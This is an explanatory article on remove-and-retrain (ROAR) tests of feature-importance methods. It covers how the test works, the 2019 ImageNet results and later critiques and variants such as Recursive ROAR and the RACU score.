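# Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) tests of feature importance: how they work, why they cannot cover all feature subsets, and what is used instead

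## Feature importance scores and the problem of checking them

Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) is a test of feature importance scores, which estimate how much each part of an input, such as a pixel in a photograph or a word in a review, contributed to a machine-learning model's output. Dozens of methods produce these scores, and the methods often disagree. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed ROAR to distinguish good methods from bad ones. The test deletes the features that a method ranks highest, trains a new model on the rest, and measures how far accuracy falls.

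The accuracy of the scores matters in practice. A clinician may want to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer may be looking for the spurious cue behind an error. US law requires lenders to give the main reasons for refusing a loan, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes proposals to generate those reasons with software that produces such scores. The scores need to be checked because nobody can tell whether a score is right just by looking at it.

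### What an attribution method returns

A classifier is a function that takes an input, computes a score for each of several classes, and predicts the class with the highest score. In a neural network, the function contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights on labelled examples until the scores fit the labels. The weights then stay fixed, and researchers can measure the model's accuracy on examples held back from training.

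A feature is one input variable of the model, such as a pixel, a word token, or the age column in a table. An attribution method takes a trained model and one input and returns a numerical score for each feature. Sorting the features by score gives an importance ranking. ROAR uses only this ranking, not the sizes of the scores.

Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, illustrates this with an invented sentiment model. The model is a short list of rules, so anyone can see how it works. It applies the first rule that matches: 0.9 for "very good", 0.7 for "nice", 0.6 for "good", and 0, the neutral score, if the review contains none of these. For the review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the output is 0.9. The Shapley value, a common attribution method, ranks "good" first at 0.417, then "nice" at 0.367 and "very" at 0.116, and gives every other word zero. These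 scores add up to the output.

### The methods that recur

Most of the methods in the ROAR literature come from image classification and start from the gradient, also called a saliency or sensitivity map. This is the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much a tiny change in the pixel would move the score. For a linear model, the gradient is just the model's coefficients. For a deep network, it can miss features that affect the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, so at x = 2 the gradient is zero and x gets no credit for the rise.

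Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, accumulates gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′, which stands for the absence of information (a black image, say), to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the model's output, i indexes the feature, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the integral is ½ and x receives 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in output. For any number of features, the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum, for which Hooker and colleagues used 25 steps.

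*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which computes the gradient backwards through the network as usual but also discards negative values at every ReLU, so that only signals that increase the score pass through. This produces crisp maps. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works with regions instead of pixels. It uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, which is a stack of coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the grids and keeps the positive part. For the VGG network, this gives a heat map of only 14 × 14 cells.

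Other methods can be applied on top of any of these. In *SmoothGrad* (2017), Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues make many copies of an image with random noise added, compute a map for each copy and average the maps. They reason that gradients can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person, so a local average should be more meaningful than a single value. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each map before averaging. It was the default in the SmoothGrad code but had no publication of its own when Hooker and colleagues tested it. VarGrad, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues define it in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), takes the variance of the maps instead of their mean. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are closely related because the mean of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean. Both give large negative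 gradients as much weight as large positive ones.

SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), uses a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. It treats the features as players who share the credit for an output and gives each its Shapley value, which is the average change in the output when that feature is added to the ones already present. Most models cannot run with features missing, so SHAP averages the output over values that the absent features might have taken.

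### Three questions about importance

"Which features matter?" can mean at least three things, and a word may come top under one meaning and nowhere under another.

The narrowest question is what a particular model used for a particular input. For the film review, the model used its rule for "very good" to produce the score. Attribution methods are mostly meant to answer this question, and their success is usually called faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues define it as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. Whether the explanation is a good argument for the label is a separate property, which Camburu calls correctness. If a model rates a film highly because the review mentions Friday, an explanation that points to "Friday" is faithful, even though the word is a poor reason for the rating.

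Feature importance can also describe what a model relies on across a whole dataset. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, call this global, as opposed to local, interpretability. If few reviewers write "very good", the sentiment model may rely on "nice" for most of its outputs but not for this one. Overall reliance is a property of the model, not of the task. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) illustrates this with 300 simulated data points and two input variables. Among classifiers that all fit the points well, some depend on the first variable much more than others do.

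Then there is the information in the data, whatever any model does with it. The word "terrible" tells a reader a great deal about a review, and Camburu's model has no rule for it. Statisticians speak here of intrinsic importance. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) defines it by comparing the best possible prediction from all the features with the best possible prediction from all except those under study. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) writes it as a difference in expected error:

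importance of s = R(best predictor without s) − R(best predictor with all features)

where s is a set of features and R the expected error. The difference cannot be negative, and no particular trained model appears in it.

The questions get mixed up when features are correlated. Suppose that reviewers who write "very good" nearly always write "in fact" as well. The sentiment model has no rule for "fact", but its expected output is higher for reviews that contain the word. A version of SHAP that respects correlations in the data will therefore give "fact" some credit, while a version that fills in absent words without regard to the others will give it none. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between them depends on the application. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports that some researchers welcome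 credit for indirect influence while others find it paradoxical. It also notes that both versions have drawbacks. The first needs an additional model of how the features are related, and the second feeds the model being explained combinations of features unlike any in real data.

### Why there is no answer key

Nobody knows how much each feature matters to a real network, so researchers cannot grade an attribution method by comparing its scores with the truth. As Hooker and colleagues point out, anyone who already knew what mattered to the model would have no need to estimate it.

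Even full knowledge of the model would not fully settle which features are important. Camburu's rules are completely transparent, yet they support two defensible explanations of the film review's score. In the first, only "very" and "good" matter, because together they are enough for a score of 0.9 and neither is enough alone. In the second, "nice" also matters, and more than "very" does, because without "good" the model falls back on "nice" and gives 0.7. Some methods look for the smallest sufficient set of features and would return the first explanation, while Shapley values give the second. Any test that counts one of these explanations as wrong therefore depends on a particular definition of importance.

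Inspecting the maps by eye is a poor substitute for ground truth. Smilkov and colleagues, who had no ground truth, inspected maps for a random sample of 200 images to see whether the highlights fell on the object. But a network may really use the background. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which the leaf also gets credit, perhaps rightly. A map can also look sensible for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random ones, layer by layer from the top down. The Guided Backpropagation maps did not change, however many layers were randomized. The plain gradient maps, which looked the noisiest, changed most. A method whose maps change under this test is not necessarily faithful, but one whose maps stay the same can hardly be describing what the network learned.

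The methods also cannot be checked against one another, because they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method makes assumptions about what it means for a feature to be absent or what to compare the input with, and that a score means little without those assumptions.

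### Testing by removal

The remaining way to check a ranking is by experiment. If a feature matters to a model, removing it should change the output. Covert and colleagues count 26 explanation methods that work by simulating feature removal, and the same idea can be used to test a ranking. In a deletion test, the experimenter removes features from an input, starting with the top-ranked ones, and measures the change in the original model's output. If the ranking is good, the output should drop sharply after the first few removals. In the film review, removing "good" lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.7, and removing "nice" as well lowers it to 0.

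*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) applies the test to 30 sales series drawn at random from a panel of 174,685 and finds that deleting inputs in order of attribution degrades the forecast far faster than deleting them in random order.

The experimenter still has to decide what to remove, and that choice can change which explanation looks better. For the film review, one explanation might name "very" and "good", and another "nice" and "good". If the experimenter keeps only the named words, the first pair preserves the full score of 0.9 and the second gives 0.7, so the first explanation looks better. If the experimenter deletes the named words instead, the second looks better, because the model still returns 0.7 without "very" and "good", since "nice" remains, but returns 0 without "nice" and "good". Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between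 any two of three established faithfulness measures.

A more serious problem is that removal leaves a gap in the input. Camburu's rules work the same way on a sentence with gaps, but a neural network may not, because it needs a value for every input. "Removing" a pixel therefore means painting over it, for instance with the average colour, and a photograph with its most important pixels painted grey resembles nothing in the training set. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. If the output collapses, the test cannot show whether the model lost information it relied on or failed because the input was unfamiliar. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem in 2017 and abandoned empirical tests in favour of axioms, because every test they could think of confused the effects of altering the data with the faults of the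 model and the faults of the method. Comparing the results with random deletion helps somewhat, but random deletion scatters the removed pixels where an attribution method may cluster them, and a network may not handle both equally well.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of changes to the input and if training has prepared the model for changes of that kind. Hooker and colleagues had earlier addressed the problem more directly by training a new model on the painted-over images, so that grey patches were familiar inputs. They then measured the new model's accuracy. This model has the same architecture as the original, but it is not the model that the scores describe, and it can learn to use information that the original never used.

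## The remove-and-retrain procedure and its first results

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues first ran ROAR on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, and reported the results in a 2018 workshop paper, *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*. The full version, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2019, added two datasets, more attribution methods and an artificial example with a known right answer. The procedure is essentially the same in both papers.

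### The steps

For images, it runs as follows.

1. Train a classifier on the original training images, then fix its weights.
2. Apply the attribution method to every image in the training set and the test set. Each pixel gets a score for its contribution to the class that the model predicts.
3. Sort the pixels of each image by score and replace the top fraction t with a constant colour, the average red, green and blue values in a sample of 2,000 images.
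4. Train a new classifier with the same architecture on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
5. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with new random seeds and average the results. Then return to step 3 with another value of t.

Hooker and colleagues used t = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Step 2 happens only once, on the original model, so the same scores determine all five altered datasets. Each image has its own ranking, so the grey areas differ between images.

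The new model starts from random weights because the replacement colour has to be uninformative to the model, not just to a human observer. By training on the altered images, the model can learn that the colour grey carries no information about the label. The colour is the same for every label, although the positions of the grey pixels may vary with the label.

### Reading the curve

For an attribution method g, the test produces a curve A(t, g), the accuracy of the retrained model after removal of the top fraction t. The curve starts at the original accuracy when t = 0. It must end at the level of guessing when t = 1, because every image is then the same plain rectangle. In between, nobody knows how fast a perfect ranking ought to bring accuracy down, since that depends on how the images spread their information over the pixels. One curve alone therefore means little. What counts is the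 comparison at the same t:

g beats h at removal fraction t if A(t, g) < A(t, h)

Hooker and colleagues include two controls in the comparison. A random ranking shows how much accuracy a model loses when the same number of pixels is removed at random. A Sobel filter, an edge detector from 1968, ranks pixels by how sharply the brightness changes around them, so outlines are removed first. Attribution methods should have a clear advantage over both controls because they use the trained network's weights and the controls don't.

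Hooker and colleagues argue that when accuracy falls further than under random removal, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model too. A flat curve is harder to interpret. The removed pixels may have carried nothing useful, or the retrained model may use other pixels that carry the same information.

### An example with a known answer

To show what retraining adds, Hooker and colleagues built a dataset with 16 features, of which exactly four are informative. Each example has a hidden number z, and the label is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The features are

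x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

where a and d are fixed lists of 16 numbers. Only the first four entries of a differ from zero, so only four features contain any trace of z. The term η is noise that all 16 features share, in different proportions, and ε is a further, smaller noise term. A linear model can solve the task.

The experimenters compared the true ranking with a random one and with the worst possible one, which puts the 12 uninformative features at the top. In a deletion test without retraining, the worst ranking looked good because accuracy dropped quickly as the uninformative features were removed. Under ROAR, accuracy for this ranking stayed flat until all 12 uninformative features (75% of the total) had been removed and only informative ones remained.

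The two tests probably disagree because of the shared noise in the formula, which is roughly ten times as large as the signal. A good linear model has to subtract this noise, and the 12 features without signal help because they contain little else. When they are removed, the old weights no longer cancel the noise and the predictions fail, but a retrained model finds new weights that cancel it with the remaining features. The deletion test therefore correctly detected that the original model used those 12 features, while ROAR correctly identified which features hold information about the label.

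The flat stretch also points to a limitation. If several features carry the same information, accuracy may not change until the last of them is removed, which is one reason to measure at several values of t. Hooker and colleagues exclude models that use only one of several such features. For example, suppose features A and D carry the same information, and a decision stump (a tree with a single question) uses only A. The best ranking for that stump puts A at the top and D among the useless features. Removing A does not lower accuracy, because the retrained stump uses D instead. A random ranking may remove both features early and would then look better than the correct one.

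The remedy is to recompute the scores after each retraining. Recursive feature elimination, an older feature-selection technique, does this by fitting a model, dropping the lowest-ranked features, and then fitting and ranking again. The NeurIPS meta-review of the paper by Hooker and colleagues asked them to mention this technique. Recomputing the scores was infeasible at their scale, and they considered it unnecessary for deep networks, in which every feature can contribute to a prediction.

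### The 2019 results

The main experiments trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on three datasets: ImageNet, Birdsnap (47,386 training photographs of birds, labeled by species) and Food-101 (75,750 training photographs of dishes). On intact images, the network's accuracy was 76.68% on ImageNet, 66.65% on Birdsnap and 84.54% on Food-101. Hooker and colleagues evaluated 18 estimators, most of them variants of plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They tested each estimator on every dataset at five values of t, first removing the top-ranked pixels and then, in a second test, keeping them instead, which required 540 altered datasets. Each result was the average of five training runs.

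The random control was hard to beat. With a random 90% of the pixels removed from every ImageNet photograph, the retrained model still classified 63.53% of the test images correctly, compared with 0.5% without retraining. Retraining thus recovered 63 of the 76 percentage points that the original model had lost, so most of the drop came from unfamiliar input rather than missing information. In the workshop version, a model trained with 99% of the pixels removed still reached 45.40%. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so even a sparse sample of them preserves a rough picture.

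The table gives the accuracy (in %) of models retrained without the top-ranked 90% of pixels. Lower accuracy is evidence of a better ranking.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact images | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradients | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
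| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad on Guided Backpropagation | 64.93 | 47.71 | 69.19 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on Integrated Gradients | 29.41 | 14.93 | 27.81 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on Guided Backpropagation | 15.53 | 5.21 | 24.95 |
| VarGrad on gradients | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |
| VarGrad on Integrated Gradients | 25.25 | 16.43 | 25.15 |
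| VarGrad on Guided Backpropagation | 14.93 | 5.20 | 23.88 |

The three base methods did worse than random removal on every dataset, and worse than the edge detector too. On Birdsnap they trailed random removal by 18 to 22 points. The gap widened as more pixels were removed. For Integrated Gradients on ImageNet, it grew from half a point at 10% removal to almost five points at 90%. At 10% removal, Guided Backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets (on ImageNet, accuracy fell to 72.29%, against 72.65% for random removal), although the paper states that the base methods lost to random at every threshold. Without retraining, all three methods had appeared to work, because accuracy fell steeply as the top-ranked pixels were removed.

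Ordinary SmoothGrad, which here averaged 15 noisy maps per image, made plain gradients and Integrated Gradients worse. It improved Guided Backpropagation, but the result was still worse than a random ranking at 90% removal. The most extreme case was SmoothGrad on plain gradients for Birdsnap. With 90% of each photograph removed, the retrained model reached 65.02%, less than two points below its accuracy on intact images. A ranking that contained no information would have scored like the random control. This one did much worse, so it must have systematically placed useful pixels at the bottom of the list, where the unimportant ones should be.

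On ImageNet, applying either SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad to plain gradients reduced accuracy to about 11%, while random removal left it above 63%. These gaps are far too large to be noise, since the variance between training runs never exceeded 1.52%. The choice of base method mattered less. Plain gradients were the best base on ImageNet and Food-101, but Guided Backpropagation was better on Birdsnap.

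To find out why squaring made such a difference, Hooker and colleagues tested it without any averaging. Squaring affects a ranking in the same way as taking the absolute value: a large negative score moves from the bottom to the top. It improved every base method, lifting them slightly above random. Guided Backpropagation gained most, by 8.43 points at 90% removal. They concluded that the size of a score may be a better guide to a pixel's importance than its sign. But squaring alone accounts for only a small part of the improvement, and they could not explain the rest. They noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image, although nothing in the formulas requires this.

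### Keeping the top-ranked features instead

The second test in the 2019 paper, keep-and-retrain, reverses the procedure by keeping the top-ranked pixels and greying out all the others before training a new model. In this test, high accuracy counts in favour of the ranking.

Hooker and colleagues found that this test distinguished poorly between rankings. When the ImageNet models were trained on only the top tenth of the pixels, nearly every ranking gave an accuracy between 62% and 71%, whereas accuracies in the removal test had ranged from 10% to over 70%. They explained that it is easier to find some pixels worth keeping than to find the ones whose removal lowers accuracy the most. The redundancy of photographs fits this explanation, because models trained on a random tenth of the pixels already reach 63.6%, so a good ranking can add at most 13 points.

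Still, some rankings performed better than others, and their order is surprising. In both columns below, the model receives a tenth of each ImageNet photograph.

| Ranking | Accuracy with the top-ranked tenth | Accuracy with the bottom-ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60 | 63.53 |
| Gradients | 67.63 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 70.38 | 68.20 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 71.03 | 70.38 |
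| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 63.25 | 11.09 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on Guided Backpropagation | 62.42 | 15.53 |

Keep-and-retrain, which keeps the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, favored the opposite set of methods from the removal test. The methods that had failed the removal test now beat a random choice of pixels. The advantage was large on Birdsnap, where Integrated Gradients reached 62.64% accuracy against 37.24% for random. On ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared, which had stood out in the removal test, did slightly worse than random when applied to plain gradients or Guided Backpropagation. Applied to Integrated Gradients, it reached 67.55%, about four points better than random but below all three base methods.

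For the three base methods, the pixels at both ends of the ranking are more useful than a random sample. An Integrated Gradients ranking puts pixels with large positive scores at the top and those with large negative scores at the bottom. Both groups apparently help a new model recognize the object, and the less useful pixels lie in between.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) make this central to their explanation in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*. They repeated the removal test on three smaller image datasets with three other networks, again averaging five runs, and the attribution methods again did worse than random at 90% removal. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the retrained model reached 63.34% accuracy after random removal, 74.05% after removal by plain gradients, 79.54% by Integrated Gradients and 84.16% by SmoothGrad. On STL-10,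 another set of photographs, the difference between Integrated Gradients (60.66%) and random removal (60.19%) was within the noise.

So the 2019 measurement holds up, but Cai and colleagues dispute that the methods are no better than guesswork. They think the test gives misleading results, mainly because pixels with strongly negative scores are not removed and the new model learns from them.

Cai and colleagues also dispute the verdict on keep-and-retrain. The 2019 comparison set rankings by signed score against rankings by magnitude, which widened the differences under ROAR and made keep-and-retrain look weak by comparison. When they compared only signed rankings and kept the top tenth of the pixels on STL-10, keep-and-retrain clearly separated at least Integrated Gradients, at 71.99% accuracy, from SmoothGrad (62.71%), plain gradients (60.42%) and random selection (60.19%).

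### Early objections

The reviews that NeurIPS published of the paper by Hooker and colleagues contain many of the points debated later. One reviewer asked what ROAR measures. Attribution methods are supposed to explain a given model, but ROAR trains many new ones.

The reviewer's example was a set of handwritten digits with decoy pixels in the corners, and a model that uses only those corners. A faithful map of this model highlights only the corners. If ROAR removes them, the new model can learn to classify the images by their digits, so accuracy stays high and the map gets a bad score. A map that wrongly highlighted the digits as well would score better.

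This objection seems right, and Hooker and colleagues' caveats do not answer it. They acknowledge that the retrained model is not the original, but argue that a large drop in accuracy is good evidence that the removed features mattered. The decoy case concerns a small drop, which is what the base methods produced. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, accordingly says in its catalogue of evaluation metrics that ROAR measures how informative a method's selected features are on average, and does not directly assess the explanation of any single input.

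Two reviewers worried that coarse maps might do well for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness. A coarse method such as Grad-CAM removes pixels in blocks, so it removes a pixel together with neighbours that could have supplied the same information, while a fine-grained method usually leaves some of those neighbours in place. The two successful methods were also the ones that removed whole objects. The reviewers asked for an experiment with a coarse method. The published paper does not include one, but it does include a comparison with a deletion test, which one of them had also requested.

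The most critical reviewer considered the result largely negative, because ROAR hardly distinguished between methods apart from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, and the paper did not explain why. Another reviewer replied that one test need not separate every method, but said that the paper uses ROAR to evaluate attribution methods and does not really evaluate ROAR. Hooker and colleagues could check the test against a known answer only in the 16-feature example, which has no pixels, deep network or per-image rankings. According to the meta-review, the reviewers discussed the paper "extensively and controversially" before NeurIPS accepted it.

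### How researchers use the test now

ROAR has nevertheless become a standard benchmark. Sarpong and Commey call it one of the more defensible criteria of faithfulness because it controls for distribution shift, but note that the computation it requires has limited it to small-scale use. They say a faithful method must produce a substantially larger drop than random removal, which the base methods failed to do in 2019.

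Most current papers use the test to compare a new method with existing ones. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that its variant of Integrated Gradients lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 30% at 50% removal, lower than any other method it tests. It also summarizes each curve by the area under it, as one of the NeurIPS reviewers had suggested. A smaller area means that accuracy falls faster. This single number is convenient, but it doesn't show the value of t at which the methods differ.

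The test also works on tables, with some changes. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) averages the scores of each column over all the rows of the training data and so obtains a single ranking for the whole dataset:

r̄ⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢⱼ

where rᵢⱼ is the score of column j in row i and n is the number of rows. The experimenters then replace the top-ranked columns with their averages, retrain, and compute the area under the curve from 0 to 50% removal. Every row loses the same columns, so the pattern of gaps cannot give away the label. The price is that the test no longer concerns individual explanations at all, only the model's overall reliance on each column.

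Accuracy can also barely change when columns are removed from such data. One of the two datasets in *AGOP-IxG* records whether 30,000 credit card customers defaulted. About 78% did not, so a model that ignored every column and always predicted "no default" would be at least as accurate as the original model, which scores 77.4%. The accuracy curve therefore has almost no room to fall, whichever columns the experimenters remove.

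## What can distort a remove-and-retrain score

Hooker and colleagues introduced retraining to eliminate distribution shift, but it causes other errors. The new model learns from the altered data, which can contain information that the original model ignored or that the removal itself added.

### What the new model's accuracy measures

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe the problem in terms of mutual information. The mutual information I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If A settles a fair yes-or-no question about B, the amount is one bit. The mutual information between an image and its label limits how accurate even the best classifier can be. It doesn't fix the accuracy exactly, but more information nearly always allows a higher accuracy. A ROAR score is therefore a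 rough measurement of

I(x′; C)

where x′ is the altered image and C its class label. The original model affects this quantity only through its choice of which pixels to remove.

According to Cai and colleagues, ROAR must therefore assume that the features together carry a lot of information about the label, and that the rest carry almost none once the features that mattered most to the model are removed. This would follow if the model had used every informative feature and weighted each by how informative it is, but machine learning theory does not guarantee that. An undertrained model misses useful features, and a well-trained one may not need some of them. A faithful ranking puts such features near the bottom, so they remain after the removal and the retrained model learns to use them. Cai and colleagues conclude that ROAR in effect tests whether an attribution method has found all the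 features relevant to the task, which is more than the method was designed to do.

A related limit is that retraining makes it impossible to evaluate the explanations of one particular trained model, as Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, which adapts ROAR to text. Their results instead apply to an architecture on a task. They average over five training runs and give confidence intervals, which indicate what to expect from a typical run.

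### Redundancy and Recursive ROAR

Madsen and colleagues illustrate redundancy with the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose a sentiment model relies on "great". A faithful ranking puts "great" at the top and may put "liked" well below it. ROAR replaces "great" with a placeholder, then "movie" too, and trains a new model on the altered text each time. The new models can still classify the review as positive from the second sentence. Accuracy stays high, so a faithful ranking gets the same score as a useless one.

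Their remedy, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the scores after every removal. They mask the top 10% of the tokens, train a new model, compute new scores with that model, mask the next 10%, and so on. Tokens already masked stay masked. Once "great" is masked, the new model has to rely on something else, presumably "liked", and a faithful method will now rank that word first.

As a check, Madsen and colleagues reused Hooker and colleagues' artificial dataset, in which four of the 16 features are informative. The earlier experiment used rankings fixed in advance, but Madsen and colleagues ranked the features by the weights of a linear model trained on the data. The Recursive ROAR curve coincided with the curve for the true ranking, while ordinary ROAR made the same explanation look worse.

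To compare methods across datasets, they also reduce each curve to one number, the relative area between curves (RACU). Let bᵢ be the performance after random masking at step i, pᵢ the performance after masking by the attribution method, and b_I the performance when everything is masked. Then

RACU = area between the curves b and p ÷ area between the curve b and the level b_I

where both areas are sums of trapezoids over the masking steps. Suppose that random masking takes performance from 90 to 70 to 50 as the masked share goes from 0 to 50% to 100%, and that the attribution method takes it from 90 to 60 to 50. The first area is 5 and the second is 20, so RACU is 25%. Zero means no better than random. A score of 100% would mean that performance drops to its lowest level at once, and a stretch where the method does worse than random counts as negative area.

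Madsen and colleagues tested four importance measures on eight datasets. SST and IMDB contain film reviews, and Anemia and Diabetes contain hospital records. In SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The three bAbI sets are artificial stories with questions that require one, two or three sentences from the story to answer. The first of the two architectures is a BiLSTM with attention, a small network that processes the text in both directions and then computes a weight for each word. These attention weights are the first importance measure. The others are the size of the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients. The second architecture is RoBERTa, a pretrained language model with many layers of attention weights. There is no standard way to turn these weights into one score per word, so Madsen and colleagues tested only the other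 three measures on RoBERTa.

The table gives RACU in %.

| Dataset | BiLSTM: attention | BiLSTM: gradient | BiLSTM: input × gradient | BiLSTM: Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: input × gradient | RoBERTa: Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
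| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

Most of these scores are positive, whereas in the 2019 image results the base methods generally did worse than random removal. No measure is best for every model and dataset. On SNLI, Integrated Gradients is the worst measure for the BiLSTM and the best for RoBERTa. It takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that the extra computation is rarely worthwhile. Attention, which needs no extra computation, is among the best measures for the BiLSTM on every dataset except SST. Some of the intervals are wide, such as the one for input × gradient with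 RoBERTa on Anemia, which runs from about −14% to +31%.

The effect of recursion is clearest on the Diabetes dataset, whose records are highly repetitive and average more than 2,200 tokens. Under ordinary ROAR, neither the gradient nor input × gradient could be distinguished from a random ranking for either architecture, but under Recursive ROAR both measures were clearly better than random.

The 10% steps still leave some redundancy, because when two words carry the same information and one is masked, the other can't move up the ranking until the next round. Madsen and colleagues tried masking one token at a time, but only for the first ten tokens, since each step requires retraining the model. For RoBERTa on bAbI-3, accuracy was 65% after masking the top 10% of tokens by gradient (about 30) in one step, but 30% after masking just ten tokens one at a time. Their general conclusions held,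 but the scores in the table are probably too low for methods that work well.

The recursion also changes what the test measures. After the first step, the scores describe a retrained model, and after the fifth, they describe a model trained with half of each text removed. A good curve is evidence that the method can find what successive models rely on, but it gives little evidence about whether the original ranking was right beyond its first tenth. This is a minor limitation when choosing an attribution method but a serious one when checking a single explanation.

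Madsen and colleagues treat a curve no better than random as a sign that the method is unfaithful, because redundancy can no longer explain the result. That seems too strong, because other distortions remain. All three negative scores in the table belong to input × gradient and Integrated Gradients, the two measures that can assign negative importance to a word. Three scores are limited evidence, and the same two measures do best on SST with the BiLSTM, but negative importance values are known to cause problems in images.

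### Features with negative scores

A negative score means that a feature counted against the class. Features with negative scores remain in the data, and Cai and colleagues argue that they become more informative about the label once other features are removed.

In an invented example, a stroke appears in 100 images of handwritten digits, 40 of them sevens and 60 of them ones. Given the stroke, a model should assign "one" a higher probability than "seven". In the ones, the stroke therefore gets a high positive score and ROAR removes it. In the sevens, it counts as evidence for the wrong digit, gets a negative score and stays. Before the removal, only 40% of the images with the stroke were sevens. Afterwards all of them are, so the retrained model can use the stroke to identify sevens.

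Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this for a feature that two classes share. Their proof uses an approximation and assumes that the feature is more common than the class itself, which sharing alone does not ensure. The result doesn't depend on either, since it also holds whenever the feature made the class more likely to begin with. But it does require the removal to delete the feature from every image of one class and from none of the other, and real attribution maps don't separate the classes that cleanly.

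They also explain why negative attribution scores can fall on the object that the label names. Classifiers usually turn their class scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so a feature can raise the score of the right class but lower its probability if it raises the other scores more. For example, if three classes each have a score of 0, each has a probability of one third. A feature that adds 1 to the score of the right class and 2 to each of the others lowers the probability of the right class to about 16%. An attribution method that explains the probability will correctly give this feature a negative score.

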